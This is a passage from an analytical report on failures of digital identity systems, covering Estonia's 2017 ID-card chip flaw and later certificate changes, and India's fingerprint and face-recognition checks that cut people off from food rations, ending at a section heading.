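The second algorithm on the chip mattered most, because without it Estonia would probably have faced the year of card replacement that Cybernetica described. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) acknowledges that the country would have suffered much more if the card had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

People could also use card readers to renew their cards at home. Police offices renewed about 35,000 cards by 9 November, and at that pace they alone would have needed several months to renew the 494,000 cards that people eventually updated. Estonia could suspend certificates, whereas other countries revoked theirs, according to RIA. Suspension let the state disable the vulnerable cards while their owners kept renewing them from home.

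Mobile-ID was a useful but small fallback. It gained 26,000 users during the crisis and reached 160,000, while about 520,000 people had used an ID card electronically in the previous year. The phone service ran on a different chip, which protected it from this flaw, but it still depended on SK ID Solutions, which managed the certificates for both. One of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said a company in that position could fail a security audit, face a legal or political attack, or be sold by its owners.

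Estonia also had engineers nearby who knew the system. RIA developed the update with SK and Estonian IT companies, and the government told them to spend whatever they needed. Several interviewees thought the response went well because the people involved already knew each other and what each could do. That familiarity is an advantage of a country of 1.3 million people, and a larger one could not easily copy it.

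Spain's cards had the same flaw, but the country had fewer of these advantages. It had not realised from Estonia's notice that its own cards were affected, so it probably lost weeks it could have used to prepare. In November it also switched off certificates, but press reports described confusion among cardholders, who could no longer use their cards online and did not yet have an update. Many more cards were at risk than in Estonia, though daily life was probably affected less, because Estonians depended on their cards for so many more services.

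### Lessons from the study and from RIA

The study that RIA commissioned from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) rests on 32 interviews with 41 experts, most of whom had worked on the crisis. Their accounts are good evidence of what happened inside the government, but much weaker evidence of how the crisis affected hospital patients or shop owners who could not sign invoices.

The interviews show that Estonia had rehearsed almost exactly this crisis in a 2015 exercise, in which officials had to deal with 390,000 faulty certificates. Participants thought the scenario unlikely and did not take it seriously. They revoked the certificates on paper without finding out what would stop working, and the only result was a vague instruction to "find out responsibilities". Two years later the state still had no complete list of the services that depended on the card, so it could not tell at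 first how serious a shutdown would be. Some interviewees doubted that a better exercise would have improved the response. It might not have sped up the engineering, but it could have produced a list of the dependent services.

The state also did not use its emergency plan. Nobody had broken an Estonian card, so officials classed the flaw as a risk rather than an incident, and nobody wanted to declare an emergency. They improvised an informal procedure, which one interviewee called the "this-is-not-a-crisis" protocol. Another asked what the emergency law and the exercises were for if officials did something completely different in a real case. Valtna-Dvořák recommends writing the informal procedure into the formal rules, so that they cover serious weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. She also recommends putting one institution in charge, since RIA had led the response without a clear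 mandate, and holding practical exercises that include every organisation involved.

RIA's own recommendations, published in May 2018, were broader. It wanted better ways for governments and suppliers to tell each other about weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It also advised governments to plan for the loss of an identity system, and to pool their influence when they develop, buy and certify technology, because no single state can fix a fault in a product that it only buys. Its advice to be open with the public and the media is the best supported, because the early announcement gave services and cardholders two months to prepare.

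The advice on planning is harder to follow. RIA pointed out that meeting in person and signing on paper was no longer an acceptable alternative for most of the nearly 5,000 services that accepted the card. It therefore wanted more electronic alternatives, but these would not by themselves end the dependence on SK.

The cabinet discussed a memorandum on the lessons in April 2018. A later white paper on identity management, on the website of RIA (2022), cites the memorandum. The white paper left out the identification of companies and devices, although its working groups had raised the subject several times and saw a critical need for work on it. Estonia's plan to give AI agents identities has since made the question more pressing.

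### New cards, cancelled cards and quantum computers

Thales, which now owns Gemalto, says that the new cards it makes for Estonia accept remote software updates, so a new threat does not require a new card. Estonia could already update cards remotely in 2017, but it was limited by how many the system could update at once. Only a large exercise or a real emergency will show whether that has improved.

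Other cards will stop working on 9 December 2026, when the police board invalidates the certificates of more than 9,000 people's digi-IDs, according to Tähismaa (2026), in *Politsei*. A digi-ID is a card that works only online, for logging in and signing. Nearly 19,500 e-residents, foreigners to whom Estonia gives a digital identity, will also lose their certificates. The change affects digi-IDs issued up to 16 May 2024. It does not affect ordinary ID cards or residence permit cards.

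Nobody has found a security flaw in these cards, whose chip is losing its certification in 2026. Liis Valk, who heads the police board's identity bureau, said that changes to EU law had made the conditions for certification stricter, and that the board's contractor had been unable to renew the certification of the chip in cards already in use. Certification is a formal finding that the chip is secure enough. Without it, the state has to cancel the separate certificates that tie keys to people. The chip that turned out to be faulty in 2017 had been certified. In both cases the state depended on a judgement about the chip that it could not make itself, and it could not get the chip certified without its contractor.

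The police board is informing everyone affected individually. It stopped issuing digi-IDs to residents in May 2025, so residents cannot exchange the old card for a new one. Valk's bureau advises them to use their ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, an app-based alternative, and advises e-residents to take up Smart-ID or apply early for a new document. The EU rules also affect Mobile-ID, the main fallback in 2017, whose users must replace their SIM cards by 19 May 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Estonian operators upgrade SIMs for new mobile ID standards*. These changes are planned and come with months of notice, so they are far easier to manage than the 2017 crisis, but they show that one change in the law can affect a card and its fallback at nearly the same time.

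Quantum computers pose a larger problem because a sufficiently powerful one could break both RSA and the elliptic curves that replaced it on Estonia's cards. Switching from one to the other, as Estonia did in 2017, would not work again. Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026) reports that the police board expects to be ready to move the cards to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030 and has begun talks with its contractors. The article appeared days after Anthropic, a US AI company, announced that its models had made a mathematical breakthrough with possible consequences for online encryption, and after the US National Security Agency warned about recent AI advances in the field.

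Anthropic's results concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the cryptography meant to replace today's methods. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), found in its "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" that the new attack does not break the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods. Estonia may therefore have to change its cards' cryptography more than once. After the 2017 repair, Cybernetica recommended that new identity systems allow for such changes, including to algorithms that do not exist yet.

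Valk said that cards already in circulation remain secure and valid until they expire. Estonian cards have typically lasted five years, so one issued shortly before a changeover in 2030 could still be in use in 2035. Whether the state can update such cards or must replace them depends on what their chips can run. Some encouraging evidence comes from the United States, where the General Services Administration has begun running quantum-resistant encryption on its employees' identity cards (Johnson, 2026, *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work*). Estonia's government has not yet determined how much extra money a faster transition would need.

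## Fingerprint checks and food rations in India

Failures in India's system are harder to count than those in Estonia, which in 2017 could list every faulty card and write to its holder. When an old woman's fingerprint fails at an Indian ration shop, she goes home without rice, and the only trace may be one failed transaction among millions. The best estimates of how many people have been turned away like this come from economists who interviewed households.

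The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) has issued Aadhaar's 12-digit numbers since September 2010. When a shop or bank sends it a number and a fingerprint, UIDAI compares them with its central database and answers yes or no. To stop people drawing benefits twice or under invented names, the government required Aadhaar for more and more welfare schemes. Opponents went to court, but in September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar law four to one and let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare. Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, argues that the evidence for the system's accuracy and savings is weaker than its international reputation suggests.

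The largest of these welfare schemes is the Public Distribution System, which sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through more than half a million shops. A household with a ration card can buy 5 kg a month for each member, at 10 to 20% of the market price. The licensed dealers who run the shops can make a large profit by selling the grain elsewhere. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) cites an estimate that 42% of the grain did not reach households in 2011–12.

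### Where a household can lose its ration

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began putting electronic machines in its ration shops in August 2016. The dealer typed in the ration card number, and the machine listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The dealer selected the customer from the list, and the customer placed a finger on the scanner. In 81% of shops, the machine had to check the print against UIDAI's database over the phone network. Machines in the other shops could work offline at least some of the time, storing the print and uploading it later. After three failed attempts, the customer could ask for a code by text message.

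A household could lose its grain at any of these steps. If nobody's Aadhaar number was linked to the card, the machine had no one to list. If the only linked member was ill or away for work, nobody else could collect the grain. Before the machines, a neighbour often did. People with worn fingerprints could fail all three attempts, and the code helped only those with a phone. A shop that depended on the network could not check anybody when the connection was down.

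The dealer could also cheat. According to Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, some dealers told customers that a check had failed when it had succeeded. Others took the fingerprint and handed over less grain than they recorded, a practice so common that it has a name, *katauti*. A fingerprint check doesn't prevent *katauti*, because it confirms who the customer is, not how much grain they receive. Finally, the state could cancel a household's ration card, leaving it with nothing to collect.

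### The Jharkhand experiment

The state government planned to install machines in every shop, and it let Muralidharan and colleagues choose at random which of 132 blocks (sub-districts of about 96,000 people each) got them first. The machines arrived in 87 blocks from August 2016 and in the other 45 the following April or May. The blocks were in ten districts, and the researchers chose the sample to represent 15.1 million people entitled to rations. They surveyed 3,840 households up to four times during 2016 and 2017, compared what families said they had received with what the government had sent to the shops, and counted the difference as leakage.

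In the areas still waiting for fingerprint machines, the government sent goods worth 579 rupees (about $9) a month per card, and households received 463 rupees' worth. The missing 20% was mostly due to the roughly 15% of households that got nothing in a given month. Among households that never collected, only 1% said it was because they did not need the ration. At most 3% of cards belonged to people who did not exist, so the problem that fingerprints are best at solving was already rare.

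From January to March 2017 the researchers measured the effect of the fingerprint check alone. The check saved the government no money and made no measurable difference to leakage or to what the average household received. But wasted trips to the shop doubled, and the cost of collecting rations, including lost working time, rose from 41 to 48 rupees a month. The machines cost the state another 6 rupees per card.

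Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment did much worse than average. They made up about 23% of households and were poorer and less educated than the rest. The machines raised their chance of receiving nothing in a given month by 10 percentage points and reduced the value of their rations by 49 rupees. Across all households, the chance of receiving nothing rose by 2.4 points, which the researchers translate into nearly 300,000 people. This overall increase barely passes a loose test of statistical significance, but the loss among unlinked households is much clearer. Weak phone coverage, which many critics had feared most, did not make the results worse.

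### Deducting the grain that should have been in the shop

The state had always sent each shop enough grain for everyone on its list, however little the dealer had handed out the month before. The machines recorded sales, so in July 2017 the state began subtracting from each delivery the grain the dealer should still have had in stock, which the researchers call reconciliation. If a dealer received 100 kg and recorded sales of 85 kg, he should have 15 kg left and need only 85 kg more to serve everyone next month.

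Jharkhand also applied the rule retroactively, deducting all the grain that dealers should have accumulated since their machines arrived, a period of eleven months in the early blocks and two in the late ones. By the end of June, the average dealer in the early blocks had 7.7 tonnes on the books, roughly a month's supply, compared with 3.3 tonnes in the late blocks. Many dealers no longer had the grain. Some had probably sold it, and some may have let it spoil. The state cut their supplies anyway, and the dealers passed part of the shortfall on to their customers.

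The table shows the change in monthly value per ration card, in rupees. The reconciliation figures cover only rice and wheat because the state did not reconcile other goods.

| Stage | Sent by the government | Received by households | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check alone | +12 | no measurable change | no measurable change |
| Reconciliation, first month, early blocks | −182 | −62 | −120 |
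| Reconciliation, first month, late blocks | −92 | −20 | −72 |
| Reconciliation, four-month average, early blocks | −86 | −42 | −44 |
| Reconciliation, four-month average, late blocks | −46 | −16 | −30 |

In July 2017 the share of people who received nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early blocks and 4.3 points in the late ones. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.2 and 1.7 million people lost their rations that month because of reconciliation. They give a range mainly because they did not know when districts outside the experiment had received their machines. They add the 300,000 people affected by the fingerprint check to reach their headline figure of 1.5 to 2 million who lost access at some point. Many of these people will have gone without rations for a month or two and then received them again.

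Dealers and customers both complained, and dealers won exemptions. The state suspended reconciliation after four months and brought it back in August 2018.

In the interviews, households also reported receiving less grain than the machines had recorded. They had some reason to accept this, because under reconciliation a dealer who recorded smaller sales would get less grain the next month. An official who checked only the machine's log would have seen a correct fingerprint beside an inflated quantity.

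### Cancelled cards

Meanwhile, Jharkhand was cancelling ration cards. In March 2017 the state's most senior civil servant announced that every card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. That September the state listed the mass cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. It gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million at different times, and as of 2020 it had not published the list of cancelled cards.

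In the ten districts of the study, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, about 6% of the total and three times the share it had removed in the previous two years. It deleted 36% of cards with no linked number, compared with 2% of the others. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that 213 of the 3,901 sampled cards had been cancelled, and 26 of those were fake. With only 213 cancelled cards in the sample, the 88% figure could be off by about four or five points either way. If those cards are representative, about 127,000 real households in the ten districts lost their cards.

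The researchers checked whether a household existed, but not whether it still qualified for rations, so The Wire went too far in reporting that these households qualified. Drèze and colleagues concede that some may not have been eligible, but think these were a small minority, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify and the state was not checking eligibility when it cancelled the cards.

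The state did not tell the holders that their cards had been cancelled or give them a reason. The family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district, was among those who lost their cards. She died on 28 September 2017 after going hungry for a long time. The government blamed malaria, but the state food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

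### The dispute over the results

Drèze and Khera had already reached a similar conclusion about the fingerprint check. In June 2017, with Somanchi and Nazar Khalid, they surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages across eight districts of Jharkhand. They concluded that the check had caused "pain without gain". It barely reduced leakage, because impersonation was never a serious problem, and it caused hardship for widows, older people and manual workers. Their study had a smaller sample than the experiment and no random assignment, but the experiment confirmed their finding.

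In September 2020 Drèze, Khera and Somanchi objected to how the economists had described reconciliation in articles for the public. They said the articles claimed that leakage "did go down" without mentioning that the reform had collapsed within four months. They also said the articles implied that the finding came from the randomised experiment, although reconciliation had started everywhere at once. Finally, they complained that the economists had quoted the first month, when two thirds of the cut in supplies in the early blocks came out of leakage, although over four months the share was about half.

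In their reply that October, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have said which results were experimental, but they defended the finding itself on several grounds. Leakage of rice and wheat fell abruptly in July 2017, the month reconciliation started, with no such drop for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The fall was also larger where dealers had more stock on the books, a difference the researchers had in effect assigned at random. They pointed out that their critics accepted the finding that households had lost out, which rested on the same method. They preferred the first-month figures because the state had enforced its rules most strictly then.

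This is convincing evidence that reconciliation caused the July fall, but it does not show whether the fall would last. The researchers measured leakage as goods sent minus goods received, so grain still in a dealer's storeroom counted as leaked. When the state cut supplies and dealers handed out some of that grain, measured leakage fell. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi therefore describe the episode as a "temporary recovery of past leakages", which would have stopped once the old stock ran out.

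Muralidharan and colleagues compared early blocks with late ones to estimate whether leakage would also have fallen if dealers had started with no recorded stock. On this "clean slate", the state would have sent 59 rupees less per card, households would have lost nothing, and 77% of the leakage would have disappeared. The estimate assumes that having the machines for nine months longer changed the effect of reconciliation only by adding to dealers' recorded stock. That may not be quite true, since dealers in the early blocks had also had longer to learn how to get round the machines. Critics call the estimate "very speculative". It is a reasonable forecast, but Jharkhand never tried this policy, and neither side had data from after reconciliation returned in 2018.

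Drèze, Khera and Somanchi would replace online fingerprint checks with smart cards, which are simpler and could supply the same sales records. Muralidharan and colleagues instead think the results depend on what a government is trying to achieve. Their earlier study of biometric smart cards for wage and pension payments in the state of Andhra Pradesh found that leakage fell and recipients were better off. Officials there could override a failed check by hand, and after two years fewer than half of payments used biometrics. Jharkhand reached over 90% in six months and had no working override. In Andhra Pradesh 93% of those surveyed liked the reform, compared with 44% in Jharkhand. The two states differed in many other ways, but a manual override seems to matter more than the choice between a card and an online check.

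The government could not have learned most of this from its own accounts. Jharkhand officials often cited the drop in grain sent to shops as proof of reduced corruption. But in the early blocks, between a third and a half of that drop, depending on the period, was food that families had stopped receiving.

### The national audit of UIDAI

India's national auditor examined the work of UIDAI, the country's identity agency, from 2014 to 2019 and reported to Parliament in April 2022 (*Audit Report on 'Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India' Presented*, 2022). The full report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2021), found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentication failed. UIDAI told the auditors that it does not receive the location of a check, so it had no breakdown for Jharkhand or any other state.

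UIDAI said that the success rate of fingerprint checks had risen from 70–72% in 2016–17 to 74–76% in 2019–20, though it did not show the auditors how it had calculated this. Even on these figures, about one check in four failed in 2019–20. The finance ministry's 2016–17 Economic Survey cited estimated failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 6% in Gujarat. These rates count transactions, so they do not measure how many people never got through. Many people succeed on a later attempt, which helps explain how Jharkhand's failure rate could be so high while the fingerprint check shut out about 2% of people.

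Some failures started at enrolment. After four unsuccessful attempts to capture good fingerprints, a clerk could force the system to accept poor ones. UIDAI defended this as a way to include people who would otherwise get no number, which is a fair reason, but it then charged them to replace the bad scans. Holders made 30.4 million biometric updates in 2018–19, and 73% were of the kind they had to pay for. The auditors took this as a sign of widespread authentication failure, which is only partly justified because UIDAI also recommends that adults renew their scans every ten years. The auditors' recommendation to review the fee is still sound, because UIDAI admitted that it could not tell whose fault a failure was.

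The auditors were most critical of how UIDAI handled its suppliers. HCL Infosystems, an Indian IT company, ran UIDAI's technology under a seven-year contract from 2012 worth about 19.8 billion rupees. HCL chose three companies to provide the matching software. UIDAI wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The contract limited how often the software could accept the wrong person or reject the right one, and let UIDAI deduct money if HCL exceeded those limits.

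The software regularly missed the accuracy limits. UIDAI's own technology centre recommended deducting 132.9 million rupees for the period up to January 2019, less than 1% of the contract's value, but UIDAI deducted nothing for these failures. It explained that the contract capped deductions at 20% of each quarterly payment, and that HCL had already reached the cap through other failures. UIDAI also could not deduct from the money for biometric services. HCL could have penalised the software companies itself, but in November 2016 it had agreed, with UIDAI's consent, to waive their penalties whenever UIDAI waived HCL's. As a result, neither HCL nor the software companies paid a penalty for missing the accuracy limits.

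By October 2020 UIDAI had signed contracts directly with three new software suppliers, with penalties for poor accuracy, and was claiming the old damages from HCL in arbitration. Its position resembled Estonia's before 2017. UIDAI had no technical staff of its own and used people hired through an outside institute. The auditors did not receive the complete files on how UIDAI had awarded its main contracts, and said they could give no reasonable assurance about them.

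### Who answers for a failed check

When a fingerprint check fails at a ration shop, UIDAI knows that it failed, but not whether the customer went home with food. The dealer knows what happened at the counter but cannot see why the print did not match. The state government keeps the list of ration cards and decides, under the central food department's rules, what a dealer may do after a failure. Other ministries set their own rules for pensions, scholarships and wages.

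It is hard to complain to the right body because UIDAI can update a woman's fingerprints, the food department can order the shop to give her rice, and neither can do both. The ration system has formal complaint channels, but Muralidharan and colleagues report that people rarely use them and generally consider them ineffective.

UIDAI's own complaints system did not work well either. Its regional offices took complaints without entering them in the central system and did not pass unresolved ones up to headquarters, so people had to start again. In March 2021 about 48,000 complaints were open, 7,020 of them for more than a month. Most were not about food, but in Jharkhand a slow answer to one that was could mean a family lost part of its ration, because households could collect grain only for the current and previous months.

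The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how many people were shut out. UIDAI's central system received 446,269 complaints about authentication in 2018–19, about nine times as many as the year before. UIDAI carried out 10.8 billion checks that year, or about 24,000 for every complaint, while about a quarter of fingerprint checks were failing.

Members of Parliament have raised the problem with both sides separately. In July 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the national auditor's reports, questioned UIDAI. Members of several parties said that worn fingerprints and ageing eyes were keeping people from food and public work, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. UIDAI acknowledged the difficulty, said it was upgrading its systems, and got six weeks to produce a plan. The committee also asked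 for a scientific examination of the central database, Joy reports in the newspaper Deccan Herald. UIDAI can improve its matching, but it cannot make a state hand out grain when the match fails. It also received only 5.7 billion rupees for 2026–27 after asking for 22.7 billion, according to ThePrint's *As UIDAI's budget falls to a fourth of funds sought*.

A different committee looked at the food department a year later. *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026) summarises its July 2026 report. Almost every ration card is now linked to an Aadhaar number, so the cause of most of the harm from Jharkhand's fingerprint checks has largely gone. The committee still found that fingerprint checks failed for older people and manual workers, that shops lacked a network, and that complaints went unanswered. It asked for other ways to prove identity and a quarterly review of every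 state.

The same committee said that removing 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 had improved the targeting of the subsidy. It also reported 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries, most of them on unused cards, and asked for a deadline to verify them. An unused card is weak evidence of fraud. In Jharkhand, nearly all the households that never collected their rations wanted them, and had either tried and failed or given up. Verification will help if officials visit these families, but sending a notice and deleting the cards of those who do not reply will do harm.

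The fallbacks still vary between authorities. In September 2026 the central government ordered shops to stop supplying cardholders who had not registered their fingerprints from 1 October, but the state of Tamil Nadu told its officials to keep supplying them, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026). Two weeks later the social justice ministry announced that people could receive its benefits without Aadhaar, as Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) reported. The rule covers only the ministry's own schemes, not rations. In the same month Kushinagar, one district in Uttar Pradesh, began letting older people whose scans fail collect their rations with a code sent to a phone, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Jharkhand's machines had offered the same option ten years earlier.

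## Face recognition for nutrition rations in India

Face checks avoid the problem of worn fingerprints and need only a phone camera, not a scanner. An official at Rajasthan's state data centre said UIDAI had recommended them because fingers become coarse with age, according to Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026). In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made a face match compulsory in a programme that feeds pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. Pregnant women's faces are among the hardest to match because pregnancy can change their weight, complexion and hair within months.

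The programme, Integrated Child Development Services, began in 1975 and runs through about 1.4 million local centres called Anganwadis. Children aged three to six eat a cooked meal at the centre, according to *Take Home Ration Distribution Under ICDS* (2025), an answer to Parliament from the Ministry of Women and Child Development. Pregnant women, nursing mothers, children from six months to three years and some adolescent girls get take-home rations such as fortified flour. The Anganwadi workers, mostly women from the same village, hand out the food and record it in the Poshan Tracker, a phone app the ministry launched in March 2021.

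The ministry tried the face check in five states and the city of Chandigarh from August 2024, and offered it nationwide as an option that December. An order of 30 May 2025 made it compulsory from 1 July. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* (2025) reported that an update removed the option to skip the check. Workers received messages the day before telling them to reinstall the app.

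### From photograph to food

A woman must first link her Aadhaar number to her record in the app. The worker enters the number, and a one-time code goes to the phone registered with Aadhaar. The worker then photographs the woman, who blinks to show that she is a live person, and software compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph. The ministry says she needs to do this only once, but she has to pass another face match each time she collects food.

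Workers describe a more laborious procedure. One in Delhi told Down To Earth that she had to enter a new code at every distribution, and that the phone was usually with the recipient's husband, who might not answer if he was at work. Some people refused to share codes because they feared scams.

It is also unclear which photograph the software uses for the repeat checks. Most of the women in press reports blamed an Aadhaar photograph taken years before. But in *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job* (Rizwan, 2025), a Delhi worker asked a pregnant woman to cover her head as she had in the picture stored in the app. Shivashankar reported in Deccan Herald that a worker in Karnataka complained that the app failed to match a woman with "the previous time". A recent photograph should reduce the errors caused by ageing, but one taken early in a pregnancy may still not match the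 woman's face near the end of it.

When a match failed, workers tried better light or another angle, or asked the woman to wipe off sweat or lipstick. They could also visit her at home or tell her to come back. The woman in Delhi, who was eight months pregnant, was matched on her third day of trying.

### What Decode found

Decode, the investigations section of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, interviewed more than 15 workers in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka, as well as mothers who had lost their rations. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand whose Aadhaar photograph dated from when she was 18. Her husband had the registered phone at a building site in Delhi, so she could not receive a code either. Her rations stopped ten weeks after she gave birth. An anaemic pregnant woman in Bihar had gone four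 months without rations when Rizwan met her. She had travelled to the block office twice to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down.

Decode also asked Anoop, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland, to examine the app's installation file. He found components of ML Kit, a free Google toolkit for app developers, including its face detection library. Face detection finds a face in an image, while face recognition compares that face with another image to decide whether both show the same person. Google told Decode that ML Kit cannot identify specific people and that Google cannot see which apps use it.

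Rizwan's article nevertheless described a "Google algorithm" as deciding whether women got food, which goes further than the evidence. Decode's follow-up, Pulitzer Center's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026), reports more accurately that ML Kit finds the face and an undisclosed system does the matching. ML Kit can still cause a failure, for example if it finds no face in a dark room, but the undisclosed system decides whether a woman's face matches her photograph. The public doesn't know who makes that system. It might be UIDAI's own, which Rajasthan uses for pensioners, or another supplier's.

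The ministry says that a parent or guardian can do the face check for any child under six, so a child can lose a place because the mother's face does not match. In the follow-up article, one worker in Jharkhand said her supervisors told her to remove at least four children for this reason. A four-year-old at the same centre had no Aadhaar number because the government did not recognise the birth certificate from the private hospital where she was born. She could not use her mother's number because her mother's face no longer matched. The worker fed her anyway, sharing food meant for 30 children among 42.

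### What a missing record can mean

Decode reported that only 52.7% of eligible people had received rations through face recognition by the end of 2025, and concluded that nearly half had been "locked out". The figure came from ministry sources, and Madhukalya (2026) published it in *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* with the underlying counts of 47.3 million eligible people, 45.1 million who had completed their paperwork, and 27.9 million who had received rations. But 27.9 million is 59% of 47.3 million, not 52.7%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or refers to a different group.

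On these counts, about 19 million people had no ration recorded through the face check, and about 17 million of them had probably already matched their photograph at least once. The ministry told Parliament that 44.4 million people had completed both the identity check and face matching by 30 November, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 89 Per Cent Take-Home Ration Beneficiary Verification Under FRS*. The 45.1 million looks like the same count a month later. If so, an old Aadhaar picture is unlikely to be the main reason for the missing records.

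Some of them may have failed a later match. Others may have got food that the app did not record. One worker in Delhi, after three failed home visits to a new mother, gave her the packet and made a manual entry. Others may have had nothing to collect, since many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months. Women may also have moved away or decided the packet was not worth another trip. The figures do not separate these causes, so they cannot show how many people the face check turned away.

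Rizwan also calculated that more than a million women could lose out if one centre in ten had as many failures as a centre in Bihar that had removed eight women. The arithmetic is right, but nothing supports the assumption of one in ten. Decode's survey of 163 workers, three quarters of whom reported frequent network failures, is too small to give a national rate. The interviews do show that the check has stopped food for people in several states who were entitled to it, for reasons they could not fix. Shivashankar separately reported mismatches and server failures in Karnataka in July 2025, so Decode is not the only source for these problems.

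### The ministry's case and its 98%

The Ministry of Women and Child Development wants to remove duplicate and invented beneficiaries, stop the diversion of food and make distribution more transparent. These are reasonable aims. A dishonest worker could register women who do not exist and sell their rations, and a face check would make that harder. The ministry told Parliament in another answer, *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), that the check ensures food goes only to the person registered.

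The ministry has not published how many false claims the check has prevented. Reetika Khera, the economist who studied fingerprint checks in Jharkhand, told Decode there was no rigorous evidence of how much food people were diverting from the programme. Like a fingerprint check, a face match cannot detect a short packet or a missing delivery. During the seven months when the check was optional, the ministry could have learned more by comparing stocks and deliveries at centres that used it with those at centres that did not.

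In the summer of 2026 two opposition members of Parliament, Mansoor Ali Khan and Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the app. The ministry did not give that number, but answered that 97.87% of beneficiaries had completed the identity check and face matching by June, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). That left 932,322 people unverified.

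Because the identity check happens once, the 97.87% is the share of people who have matched at least once. It does not show whether they matched this month or took any food home. A woman who passed in March and failed in April, May and June would still count as verified. According to the ministry's figures at the end of 2025, about 45 million people had passed the first stage, but only 28 million had received rations through the face check.

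The total number of beneficiaries has also changed. The table gives figures from the ministry's answers to Parliament, some of which appeared in News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries* and in Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir* (2026).

| Month | Eligible (millions) | Verified (millions) | Share verified |
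|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 49.1 | 36.9 | 75.1% |
| November 2025 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 93.2% |
| February 2026 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 97.0% |
| June 2026 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 97.9% |

Between February and June the verified share rose, but the number of verified people fell by about 3.6 million. The June figure covers "active" beneficiaries, so the ministry may have dropped dormant records. But workers also told Rizwan that supervisors, wanting to show 100% completion, had told them to delete three or four women per centre who kept failing and to enrol others who could pass. If ten of a centre's 100 women fail and the worker replaces eight of them with women who pass, the centre's reported rate rises from 90% to 98%, and eight women lose their food. Such deletions probably explain only a small part of the national fall, because most of the people who left the count had been verified, but nobody can tell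 how large a part without a record of who was deleted and why.

To answer the members' question, the ministry would need to estimate the share of people who came for food in a given month, failed the match and went home without any. It could do this by recording every attempt, the reason for each failure and whether the woman received food by another route. It already has much of the data it needs. Press Information Bureau's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), a government factsheet, reports that 51.7 million people received supplementary food for at least 21 days in May 2026. This total includes cooked meals, so it can't be compared directly with the ration figures, but it shows that the app tracks deliveries. Somebody would also have to visit a sample of homes, as the economists did in Jharkhand, because women who have given up trying would not appear in the records of failed attempts.

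Rajasthan's pension system, which uses UIDAI's face check, shows that at least some of this is practical. The state's data centre records which requests fail and why. The state does not publish the results, but officials at the centre showed them to a journalist. Between January and April 2025, 69% of face checks for the social justice department succeeded, compared with 76% of fingerprint checks and over 90% of one-time codes. These are shares of attempts, not of people. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) calls for the nutrition programme to publish its refusal rates and the outcomes of disputes. I think it should publish at least these, since Parliament can't otherwise judge whether the check does more good than harm.

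### An unidentified matcher

The face check adds at least two pieces of software to the identity system, a detector and a matcher. The ministry had not told the public about the detector before Decode found it, and has not identified the matcher. Estonia's officials at least knew who made their chip and had a contract with the company that supplied the card. Google gives away the detector, ML Kit, and doesn't know who uses it, so it could not contact the ministry directly if it found a fault that affected the app.

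The ministry has also not published an error rate for the face-matching software, or said whether anyone tested it on pregnant women. It told Parliament that an approved company had completed a security audit in October 2025, but a security audit checks whether outsiders can get at the data, not how often the software rejects the right person. Even an error rate for the general population would be a poor guide to how well the software recognizes women whose faces have recently changed. The score that counts as a match is not public either, so officials could change it without anyone outside the ministry knowing.

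Other schemes have begun to rely on the same check. In The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app*, a worker said she could not complete a pregnant woman's application for a 5,000-rupee maternity payment because the face check in the Poshan Tracker was not working. Applicants had to register within 150 days of their last period, so a woman could lose the payment as well as the food if the fault lasted too long.

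### Workers who cannot override

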